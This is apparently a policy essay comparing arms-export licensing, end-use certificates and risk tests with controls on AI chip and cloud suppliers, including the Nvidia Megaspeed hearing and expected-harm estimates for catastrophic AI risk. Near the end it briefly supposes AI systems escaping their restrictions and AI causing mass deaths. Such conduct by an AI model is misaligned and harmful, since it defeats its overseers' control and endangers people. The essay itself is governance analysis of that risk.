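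The arms industry's arguments for deferring to governments are mostly weaker for AI chip and cloud suppliers. A domestic sale rarely involves a promise to an ally, and the lab, rather than an intelligence agency, has the best information about a training run. The worry about private power still applies. A few companies supply most of the compute, and some own stakes in labs or develop models themselves. If one of them refused to supply a competitor's lab on safety grounds, outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the real reason.

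Some laws apply directly to the lab. A California law signed in 2025, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A supplier can then read a lab's framework and more easily notice if the lab doesn't follow it. But no official has to approve the framework, so a lab could comply fully while describing precautions that most experts would think inadequate.

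Labs also assess their own models, and some invite outside evaluators to test them. A lab's own assessment is useful, but it is like a licence the buyer has written for itself. Outside evaluators are more independent if the lab gives them enough access and doesn't control what they publish. They can tell a supplier what a model did in their tests, but they have no public authority to decide how much danger other people should have to accept.

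The supplier's own due diligence is therefore the closest substitute for a licence. The Guiding Principles apply to every company, whether or not a sale crosses a border, and the UN Working Group lists cloud services among the products that can have both military and civilian uses. A cloud provider could follow much the same steps as the bomb manufacturer, such as deciding who may refuse a customer and reserving the right to suspend service. It would learn less from the customer's record, though, because no AI lab has caused a catastrophe of the kind people fear.

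A provider that owns part of the lab profits if it decides the lab's work is safe, so it has the same conflict of interest as Washington over chips for China. An outside auditor could reduce the problem by checking the provider's assessment, as Alwishewa recommends for arms companies. The provider would have to let the auditor publish unfavourable findings and shouldn't be able to replace the auditor for making them.

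## End-use certificates and checks on buyers

A supplier that wants to assess a customer for itself must first learn who will hold the goods and what they will do with them. Arms exporters learn both from an end-use certificate, a signed document such as Britain's undertaking form. Officials can consult it if the weapons turn up elsewhere.

### What the buyer signs

*Standard Elements of End-User Certificates and Verification Procedures for SALW Exports* (2004) lists what end-user certificates for small arms and light weapons (SALW) should contain. Governments in Europe, Central Asia and North America agreed on the list through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

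Suppose an army orders 5,000 rifles. Its end-use certificate has to give the type and number of rifles, the contract, the exporter, the destination country and any middlemen. An officer signs it, states that the rifles are for the army, and promises that nobody else will use them. An official of the same government then certifies that the end user is genuine. A private buyer can make the same promises in its own statement, but unless its government also certifies the statement, the exporter has only the buyer's word.

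*Study on the Development of a Framework for Improving End-Use And End-User*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes three promises of differing strength that a buyer may make about re-export. The buyer may promise never to re-export the weapons, to do so only with the exporting government's written consent, or to send them only to countries listed on the certificate. The OSCE's standard is to require the exporting government's consent. In January 2023, Poland had to ask for Germany's consent before giving its German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine.

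The exporting country should then check the certificate, often through its embassy. UNODA distinguishes authentication (confirming that the signature is real and that the signatory has the authority to sign) from verification (checking that the contents are true). For example, a certificate for 5,000 rifles signed by a colonel with the authority to do so passes authentication, but it should fail verification if the colonel's army has only 2,000 soldiers.

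Officials often fail to check end-use certificates properly. The Swedish research institute SIPRI warned in 2010 that some certificates were easy to forge and that officials scrutinised them poorly. IANSA (2022), an international network of campaigners against gun violence, reported that some licensing authorities still failed to authenticate them. This lets dishonest exporters and middlemen submit false documents and hide the real buyer behind a front company.

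### Checks after delivery

An end-use certificate records what the buyer promised before the goods left. The exporting government can also require a delivery verification certificate, which proves that the end user received the goods, and it can send inspectors. The European Union's 2009 guide for licensing officials left delivery verification to each member state's discretion. Germany goes further with small arms. On a German form reproduced by umwelt-online, public-sector buyers agree that German authorities may check on site, at any time, how the weapons are used, though this right is only useful if Germany sends inspectors.

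The Arms Trade Treaty gives states a fair amount of discretion over how they deal with diversion. An exporting state must assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it, such as a joint programme with the importing state. It may also demand more documents or refuse the export. A state that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning other states and prosecuting those responsible. The treaty encourages but doesn't require its members to tell each other about trafficking routes and corrupt brokers.

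The State Department's Blue Lantern, one of two large US monitoring programmes, covers arms that companies sell abroad. Officials may check a buyer before granting the licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year they started checks on more than 390 licences and applications in 82 countries, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They closed more than 350 cases, 27% of them with an unfavourable result. The year before, the unfavourable share was more than a third, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

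| Reason for an unfavourable result, 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Damaging information about the foreign party, or doubts about its reliability | 29 |
| No confirmation that the buyer had ordered or received the goods | 20 |
| No confirmation that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

The counts for each reason add up to more than the number of unfavourable cases, so some buyers presumably failed for more than one reason. Few of the reasons prove diversion. A company that refuses an inspection may be hiding a resale, or may simply not want inspectors on its premises. The 27% also doesn't show how often American arms are diverted in general, because officials don't choose cases at random. They compare the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entries to help decide whom to check. After an unfavourable result, they may refuse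 the licence, remove the suspect party from it, add a name to the watch list or refer the case to enforcement staff.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the American government itself provides to other governments. Staff at American embassies must make at least one routine check every quarter, which they can do while visiting a base for another purpose. For sensitive items such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, they inspect the storage site and compare serial numbers once a year. Since 2022, the foreign government has been allowed to count its own stock in war zones and report the result.

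*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined what happens when these checks find a problem. It found that the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations in February 2025. Investigations of 53 were still open, and the State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. In April 2022, the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. Officials had the missile's serial number, and the tracking system showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told the auditors that he had never investigated it. Nobody established whether the adversary had captured the missile in battle, in which case the buyer would have broken no promise.

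A country that substantially violates its agreement can receive no more American arms until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurances that it won't recur. In practice, the United States seldom imposes this penalty. Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. After one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars. But GAO studied 12 selected incidents and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation.

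GAO had also found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect unauthorised use of weapons. They are much better at showing who has the weapons, because an inspector who counts the missiles in a warehouse learns whether any are missing, but not what the air force hit with the ones it fired.

### American rules for accelerators

The US government relies heavily on sellers of accelerators to find out about their buyers. Companies must question potential customers, check the answers and stay out of deals that look suspicious, as Geraghty (2026) points out in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, calls a suspicious sign a red flag. Examples include a buyer who refuses to say what the goods are for or whose business has no use for them. The seller must then inquire further before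 going ahead.

The regulations also define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer knowledge when a company deliberately disregards the facts. This is close to the moral view that a supplier is responsible for what it could and should have known. The definition doesn't make a supplier liable for every lie a customer tells, since a supplier can ask reasonable questions and still be fooled by a careful deception.

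BIS can't vet every buyer itself. It processed about 30,500 licence applications for many kinds of goods in 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) concluded that both licensing and monitoring needed improvement for firearms exports, which the Commerce Department also controls.

The government has therefore required the industry to do more checks. In January 2025 BIS added due diligence procedures that start with the manufacturer, which must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it has an accepted way of showing otherwise. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200 sales to China possible, with conditions on the buyer. The rule requires the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to stop unauthorised parties from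 using them remotely. Shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of what American customers receive.

The older controls applied to the physical chip, which made them weak against remote use. A Chinese company could rent time on accelerators in Malaysia without any of them entering China. BIS (2026) described a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions.

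Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that the accelerators will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre serves companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The rule applies worldwide. It also covers later transfers, including when a data centre that served only permitted customers starts serving a Chinese one.

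"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H200s, far more than a small business would rent but far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

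Under a new US rule, operators that already provide Chinese companies with enough compute to require a licence have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a risk of diversion, though companies based in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

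The November rule is stricter than an ordinary end-use certificate in one respect, because it makes the exporter check the data centre's large customers and their parent companies as well as the data centre itself. The army that signs for rifles will use them itself, but a data centre signs for accelerators that other companies will use. The operator will therefore need to know who owns its large customers.

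In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model with potentially dangerous capabilities. The department had still not made the rule final by the middle of 2025. Even in force, it would not have applied to an American lab renting from an American provider.

### Nvidia's buyers and the Senate hearing

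Nvidia also vets customers itself and gives some of them a special status, but that status isn't always reassuring. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reported that one of the two was a "preferred partner" of Nvidia. The other had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. A seller would want to know about Chinese ownership before approving a partner, although it doesn't prove that any chips went to China.

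The most serious questions concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that advanced chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using others located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

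Nvidia chief Jensen Huang agreed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He denied that his company had broken the rules. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would divert them. He wrote that he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

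Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public by saying that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

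Senators also asked about Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he had never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Whether or not the suspicion is true, a chief executive with a personal tie to a customer is badly placed to judge whether that customer is trustworthy.

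The hearing didn't establish that Nvidia broke the law, and President Trump has publicly supported Huang, but the investigation continues (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia board members, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

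Nvidia could have complied fully even if its chips were smuggled on a large scale. It sells much of its output through server makers and cloud companies, and someone further down the chain may break a promise that Nvidia had good reason to trust. A customer's reluctance to show inspectors its equipment is a warning sign, and refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result. Nvidia can fairly say that it noticed this sign and stopped selling. Its critics would have to show that it ignored earlier warnings. Huang's denial is about what Nvidia believed, but the legal test also covers what a company knew to be highly probable, so investigators will want to know what its staff had seen before June 2025.

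Nvidia changed its compliance arrangements in the same week. It is creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. According to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, both of them and the chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, the chief executive. The board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. That committee may matter more than the new posts, because a board can overrule its chief executive. It is too early to know whether any of these changes work.

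Huang also told the senators about Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Nvidia has deployed to help identify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. The November rule regulates who may supply and use compute but doesn't require location checks. Such checks would help with a problem arms inspectors have had for decades, because a government could notice a missing shipment without sending anyone to a warehouse. They wouldn't show who was using a chip in a permitted data centre, or what for.

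### A certificate about how a lab works

All of these instruments help to establish who holds or uses the goods and whether the stated purpose is allowed. A frontier lab in California can pass all of them, because its identity is known, its accelerators are where they should be, it has no Chinese parent company, and training AI models is a lawful purpose. Like the British form, these checks don't cover how safely the lab develops its models. The rules for exports to China don't need to cover this, since the main fear there is that the wrong people will get the compute. But a supplier can't treat a clean result as evidence of how dangerous a lab's work is.

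A certificate that covered safety could use much of the same structure as arms-trade certificates. The version below is only a sketch, and no government requires one like it.

| Arms certificate | Safety certificate for a training run |
|---|---|
| Type and number of weapons | Amount of compute, and the run the lab will use it for |
| Intended use | What the lab expects the model to be able to do, and which dangerous abilities it will test for |
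| Promise to use the weapons for nothing else | Test results that would make the lab pause the run or withhold the model |
| Promise not to re-export | Who may receive a copy of the model, and how the lab will prevent theft |
| Government certification of the end user | An outside evaluator's confirmation that the precautions are in place |
| Right to inspect after delivery | Evaluators' access during training and after release |

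Suppose a lab wants to rent 50,000 accelerators for three months. It certifies that every two weeks it will test whether the model it is training could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that it will pause the run if the model scores above a stated threshold. The cloud provider can easily confirm how many accelerators the lab is using and for how long, and would notice if the lab carried on after announcing a pause. But it would need the evaluator to confirm that the lab ran the tests, and even the evaluator might not know whether the tests were any good.

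An army generally knows what a rifle can do before buying it, but a lab can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, so even an honest lab may describe the model wrongly. The certificate would therefore have to commit the lab to whom it will tell if training produces unexpected results, how quickly it will tell them, and who has the authority to stop the run. The certificate should also expire when the plan changes, such as when the lab doubles the length of the run or gives the model new tools, because an evaluator's approval of the old plan doesn't cover the new one.

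Authentication would be harder too. An embassy can confirm a colonel's rank by telephoning the ministry, but confirming that a lab's precautions are adequate requires a standard of adequacy, and experts who disagree about the size of the danger will disagree about the standard. An evaluator could still confirm narrower claims, such as that the lab ran a named test on a certain date and that the model scored below the stated limit. A supplier would learn more from a few such claims than from a general assurance that the lab takes safety seriously.

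The promise about copies would need the most care. Investigators may be able to trace a missing missile by its serial number, but no later inspection will recover every copy of a stolen model. The lab would therefore have to show how it will guard the model before training starts, while the supplier can still refuse the compute.

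## Risk tests in arms export law: "clear risk" and "overriding risk"

A buyer with a genuine end-use certificate may still bomb a hospital, so licensing officials must also judge how the buyer is likely to behave and how much risk is too much. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty must refuse an export if there is an "overriding risk" of certain harms, while European Union countries and Britain must refuse if there is a "clear risk". Officials applying the two tests can reach opposite decisions about the same sale.

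### The bans in Article 6

Officials applying the treaty start with Article 6, which contains three absolute bans that no promise from the buyer can lift. A government may not authorise a transfer that would breach a binding UN Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo, or another treaty it has joined, such as the convention against anti-personnel mines. Under Article 6(3), it may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The bans apply to imports, brokering and goods in transit as well as exports.

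The third ban depends on what counts as knowing. According to the law article *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), an early draft covered only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" the listed crimes. Hardly any seller has that purpose, so the ban would almost never have applied. The final wording requires only knowledge, but governments disagree about whether this includes things they should have known. If only actual knowledge counts, the ban doesn't apply when UN investigators publish evidence that an army is massacring villagers but the official handling its order for rifles never reads the report.

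The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), a draft handbook for officials, collects governments' views on what counts as knowledge. Most of those that replied took it to mean reliable information available to them when they decide, and some included what they should normally have known. Others insisted on actual knowledge. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks a government must refuse a transfer if information it has or could reasonably get gives it substantial grounds to believe that the recipient would use the weapons to commit these crimes. That is the better reading, because otherwise a government could avoid having to refuse a sale by ignoring information that was readily available.

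Even so, the ban is narrow. A record of occasional unlawful air strikes rarely gives officials substantial grounds to believe that a buyer would use a particular shipment for war crimes, so they then assess most disputed sales under Article 7.

### The assessment in Article 7

Article 7 applies only to exports. Officials first assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016), in *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, give the example of weapons that help a state defend itself against insurgents or control its borders. The particular weapons being exported must make that contribution, so it isn't enough for the buyer to face a threat.

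Officials must also assess whether anyone could use the weapons to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights or the laws of war, or an offence under certain treaties on terrorism and organised crime. Since people could misuse almost any weapon, officials in practice have to estimate how likely misuse is.

The word "facilitate" covers weapons that contribute to a violation indirectly, such as rifles that soldiers use to round up prisoners whom others later execute. Casey-Maslen and colleagues interpret the word in line with the general law on states that help other states do wrong. Under that law, help that contributed significantly can be unlawful even if the wrong would have happened anyway, so a government can't rely on the inconsequence argument alone. In *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019), the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic prefers a broader meaning, "to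 make easier", because rules on complicity assign blame for past acts, while a licensing official tries to prevent future ones.

Article 7(4) also requires officials to consider the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children. They must refuse an export because of this risk only if the violence would also count as one of the violations or offences above. The Harvard clinic argues that gender-based violence is a serious human rights violation whenever state forces commit it, or when private individuals commit it and the state makes no adequate effort to prevent or punish it.

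Under Article 7(2), officials then consider what could reduce the risks. They might ask for a promise about how the buyer will use the weapons, arrange inspections, or offer to train its pilots in the laws of war. But officials decide on a licence once, and training may take years to change how an air force behaves. The draft handbook cites a finding by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that governments rarely use such training because they lack the resources. If an overriding risk remains, Article 7(3) requires officials to refuse the licence.

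### Three readings of "overriding"

The vagueness of "overriding" helped governments agree on the treaty. Beijer (2021) explains in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* that exporting states wanted to keep the right to interpret the text themselves. Those that use arms sales as a foreign policy tool also wanted to be free to give foreign policy more weight than other considerations. During the negotiations, several states tried and failed to replace "overriding" with "substantial" or a similar word.

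In ordinary English, an overriding consideration is more important than any other. If "overriding" has that meaning here, officials weigh the risk against the good the weapons would do for peace and security, and refuse only if the risk is greater. Casey-Maslen and colleagues point out that there would otherwise be little reason to ask whether the weapons would contribute to peace. This balancing reading would let a government arm people resisting a genocide, even if some of them might commit crimes. It would also let a government approve nearly any sale to an ally it considered vital to regional stability. Clapham has warned that such reasoning comes close to saying that the end justifies the means.

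Other governments treat "overriding" as a threshold of risk above which they must refuse an export, whatever its benefits. When New Zealand ratified the treaty, it declared that it would refuse any export that carried a "substantial" risk. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse if harm remained more likely than not after mitigation. These thresholds may differ widely. If a 30% chance of a war crime is substantial, New Zealand must refuse a sale that Switzerland could approve.

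The Harvard clinic offers a third reading, in which a risk is overriding if mitigation can't eliminate or substantially reduce it. The clinic adds that effective mitigation is hard to imagine when the risk of serious abuses is clear or substantial, and that such an export could hardly contribute to peace and security. The claim about peace and security goes too far, since Lend-Lease aid to the Soviet Union carried a clear risk of repression under Stalin and still helped defeat the Nazis.

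The balancing reading fits the wording best. But the governments that replied to the working group mostly described thresholds, such as a "clear", "substantial" or "high" risk. Casey-Maslen and colleagues accept that this could become the authoritative interpretation if enough states follow it. A threshold would also make it harder for a government to justify a sale, because it could no longer argue that the value of an alliance outweighs the danger to civilians.

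### "Clear risk" in the European Union and Britain

The European Union's common rules on arms exports, as amended by *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025), require member states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the goods might be used for internal repression, other serious human rights violations or serious violations of the laws of war. The rule on the laws of war previously covered only goods used to commit a violation, but it now also covers goods that facilitate one, such as the rifles that soldiers use to round up prisoners. Governments may consider their own economic interests, but not as a reason to relax these criteria.

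The rules give no percentage for a clear risk. The word "might" suggests that officials don't have to think misuse is likely, and "clear" suggests that the danger has to be evident from what they know. A 30% chance of misuse, estimated from well-documented air strikes, could then be a clear risk, while a 30% guess about an untested army might not be.

Under a separate criterion, officials must refuse an export if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the goods aggressively against another country. They must also consider the buyer's record on terrorism and international law, and they need "reliable prior knowledge" of the end use. The same criteria apply to dual-use goods on the EU's control list when there are serious grounds for believing that the end user will be an army or a security force. Officials would therefore have to consider the risk of repression if a shipment of listed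 accelerators were going to a police ministry, but they wouldn't have to apply these criteria if it were going to a hospital.

Britain's 2014 criteria closely followed the EU wording. In December 2021 the government replaced them with new criteria, under which it refuses a licence if it "determines" that there is a clear risk. The new verb emphasises that the government makes this judgement. Article 7(3) of the treaty uses the same verb, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues argue that it leaves governments a lot of discretion but still requires them to decide reasonably and in good faith.

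### One order of bombs under each test

Suppose a government is fighting rebels who shell its towns, and it orders 100 guided bombs. Its air force has flown 1,000 raids, five of which seriously violated the laws of war, and no pilot has faced trial. If the air force drops one bomb per raid and keeps violating the law at the same rate, the chance of at least one serious violation with the new bombs is about 39%. Officials expect training to reduce the rate from one raid in 200 to one in 300, which would lower that chance to about 28%. They also believe the bombs would save more civilians from shelling than they would endanger.

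| Test | What officials ask | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | Are there substantial grounds to believe the air force would use these bombs for war crimes? | No ban |
| Overriding: greater than the benefit | Is the danger greater than the protection the bombs would give? | Approve |
| Overriding: more likely than not | Is the chance of a violation above 50% after training? | Approve |
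| Overriding: substantial | Is a 28% chance of a serious violation substantial? | Refuse |
| Overriding: impossible to mitigate | Does training fail to reduce the risk substantially? | Probably refuse |
| Clear risk (EU and Britain) | Does the record make it evident that the air force might commit a violation with the bombs? | Probably refuse |

No reading of "overriding" is always the strictest. If the bombs were of little use against the rebels, officials applying the balancing test would refuse the sale, while those applying the more-likely-than-not test would still approve it. If the order grew to 500 bombs, the chance of at least one violation after training would be about 81%. The Swiss would then have to refuse, but officials who weigh benefits might still approve, because 500 bombs would also protect more people.

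A buyer could also get around the more-likely-than-not test by splitting an order for 500 bombs into five orders of 100, each with a 28% risk, so officials need to count what they have already approved.

The clear-risk test is also open to dispute. Under the EU's guidance on the criteria, isolated incidents may not be enough for a refusal, but a pattern of violations or a failure to punish them is a cause for serious concern. Officials who wanted to approve the bombs could call five bad raids in 1,000 isolated, and critics would reply that nobody was punished. British ministers and campaigners have had a similar argument over Saudi Arabia.

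### The case over arms for Saudi Arabia

In December 2015 Campaign Against Arms Trade asked the High Court to stop Britain from licensing exports of arms that Saudi forces might use in Yemen. The campaigners lost in 2017 and appealed. They relied on reports by UN experts and human rights groups about Saudi-led air strikes, including an October 2016 strike on a funeral in Sana'a that killed 132 people, according to the UN.

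The Ministry of Defence had been recording reported incidents in a database called the Tracker. An early version had a box for officials to say whether each incident had breached the laws of war, but they always left it blank, and someone later removed it. The government's lawyers argued that an exporting state is not a court and can't reliably judge another country's air strikes during a war. They also said that Britain had trained and advised the Saudi forces and that Saudi leaders had shown they took the law seriously.

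In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), the Court of Appeal accepted that the government's analysis was generally rigorous and that officials couldn't always determine whether an incident was a violation. But they could have done so for many incidents, and the court held that "at least the attempt had to be made". If violations had continued despite British training and Saudi assurances, the minister would have had a strong reason to doubt that further training and assurances would prevent them. The court concluded that the government had acted irrationally, and therefore unlawfully, by not trying to find out.

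The judges rejected the campaigners' other arguments, including the claim that the minister had to ask whether Saudi Arabia had independent courts able to punish its soldiers. They sent the decision back to the minister without ruling that the sales had to stop, and the government undertook to grant no new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen while she reconsidered.

*Exporting Arms and Criterion 2c* (Baig, 2020) reports that in July 2020 the minister told Parliament she had retaken the decisions. This time the government had assessed past incidents and found some possible violations. The minister called them isolated because they had happened at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons. She concluded that there was no clear risk, and licensing resumed. Campaign Against Arms Trade sued again, and in June 2023 the High Court dismissed the case, holding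 that her conclusion was rational. The judges heard some of the evidence in secret, so outsiders can't fully check it.

The minister's reasoning has an obvious weakness, which is that officials who look only for repeats of the same mistake could call any number of violations isolated. Suppose an air force hits a clinic because of bad intelligence, a market because a pilot misread a map, and a wedding because nobody checked the target. The three strikes have different immediate causes, but a general lack of care would explain them all.

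### Whether the tests restrain governments

Anna Stavrianakis, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Requiem for Risk* (2020) that risk assessment mainly makes arms exports look legitimate. Her main example is Britain's sales to Saudi Arabia. She says officials' uncertainty about what happened in Yemen helped the sales continue, though it might have been a reason to stop them. The blank box in the Tracker supports her argument, and so does the outcome of the litigation, since the government eventually answered the question the judges had told it to consider and then resumed licensing.

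Defenders of the tests can reply that the campaigners would have had no case if the government had been free to sell to anyone. Because of the clear-risk test, a court could require ministers to examine past air strikes, and the government promised to grant no new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen while it reconsidered. It granted some anyway, and the trade secretary, Liz Truss, apologised to the court in September 2019. Officials also refuse some sales, though in Britain they mostly cite diversion, which is an easier reason to give than an ally's conduct in a war.

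Both sides are partly right. The tests create duties that judges can review, but British judges ask only whether the minister's decision was rational, so a government that follows the right steps has wide freedom to reach the answer it wants. In some other countries, nobody can challenge an export decision in court. The Arms Trade Treaty has no enforcement body of its own, which leaves its members to question one another.

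Before 2024, governments seldom discussed particular arms transfers at meetings of the Arms Trade Treaty. A few had raised cases such as arms used in Yemen, but most discussion was about how to interpret the text. In February 2024, at the request of the State of Palestine and the campaign coalition Control Arms, a working group discussed arms transfers and the Israel-Palestine conflict. For the first time in the treaty's formal meetings, participants exchanged details of their transfers and policies concerning an ongoing war, though the session was too short for a sustained discussion. At a later meeting, delegations discussed how rulings of the International Court of Justice and findings by UN human rights experts should affect decisions under Articles 6 and 7. They stressed the importance of complying with international law but agreed on no further action.

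### What suppliers of compute could adopt

The treaty covers conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts, so a company selling accelerators has no duties under it. The company could still borrow the procedure, starting with a written assessment before it supplies anything. The treaty doesn't require the assessment to be written, but the Saudi case shows why a record is useful. The Court of Appeal found no document explaining why officials had stopped trying to judge past violations, so nobody could examine their reasons. If a cloud provider writes down why it accepted a customer, its board, an auditor or a court can check those reasons. The provider should also state in advance what level of risk would make it refuse. Otherwise it may end up using a balancing test in which a large contract outweighs almost anything.

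The supplier should then assess the buyer's record. An exporter selling to a rival state would check whether the end user has already used similar equipment to find and detain dissidents. A supplier of a domestic lab would check whether the lab has kept its safety commitments, how often its systems have escaped their restrictions, and how the lab responded. As with the air force, the supplier should ask whether several incidents with different immediate causes all point to carelessness.

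Lastly, the supplier should give weight to a precaution only to the extent that it has evidence the precaution works. Suppose a lab has had four security breaches in a year and promises staff training and better monitoring. The supplier could first rent it a small cluster and have outside testers try to break in before agreeing to a larger one. If the lab made the same promise after each of the earlier breaches, the supplier already has good evidence that the promise does little to prevent them. Similarly, an exporter can test a foreign buyer's assurances by checking what happened to the last shipment before sending the next.

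## Applying export risk tests to unlikely but catastrophic harm

A buyer's record can help a supplier assess the risk of a harm only if that kind of harm has happened before. An official who worries about unlawful air strikes can count the raids an air force has flown and the hospitals it has hit. But no AI system has killed a large part of humanity, and forecasts of the chance that one will do so range from less than one in a million to more than one in three.

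Two reasonable tests can lead to opposite decisions when a harm is unlikely but catastrophic. Switzerland reads "overriding risk" to mean that an export is more likely than not to lead to serious harm. An official who refuses exports only on that basis would refuse a shipment of bombs with a 60% chance of killing 50 civilians unlawfully, but approve a shipment of AI chips that raises the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. A colleague who also considers how many people would die may well approve the bombs and refuse the chips.

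### Expected harm and the part one supplier adds

One way to compare the two shipments is by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The figures here are illustrative. The bombs cause 0.6 × 50 = 30 expected deaths. The accelerators add 0.01 percentage points to a risk that faces 8 billion people, which gives 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths, even though the sale would almost certainly make no difference to anyone's survival.

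The probability in this calculation has to be the risk that the sale adds, which is much smaller than the total risk from AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and one lab accounts for a tenth of that risk. Losing this provider might reduce the lab's part by only 2%, because the lab could get most of its compute elsewhere. The provider then adds 5% × 10% × 2%, or 0.01%, the figure used above. This is crude, since it assumes that the labs' risks add up, but it separates the total risk, the lab's share of it, and the provider's effect on that share, which people often confuse.

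Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Risk the provider adds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| The total risk is 37% | 1 in 1,350 | 5.9 million |
| The total risk is 0.01% | 1 in 5 million | 1,600 |
| The total risk is one in a million | 1 in 500 million | 16 |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |
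| Other sellers replace all the compute | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the bombs varies far less. If the chance of the unlawful deaths were 30% or 90% instead of 60%, the expected deaths would be 15 or 45 instead of 30.

Selling the accelerators still comes out worse than selling the bombs unless the total risk is below about two in a million. A supplier could therefore be very unsure about the total risk and yet fairly confident which sale is worse. It would also need to know whether other sellers would replace the compute it refused to sell. If they would replace all of it, the sale adds no risk, however dangerous AI is.

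### What experts estimate

In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

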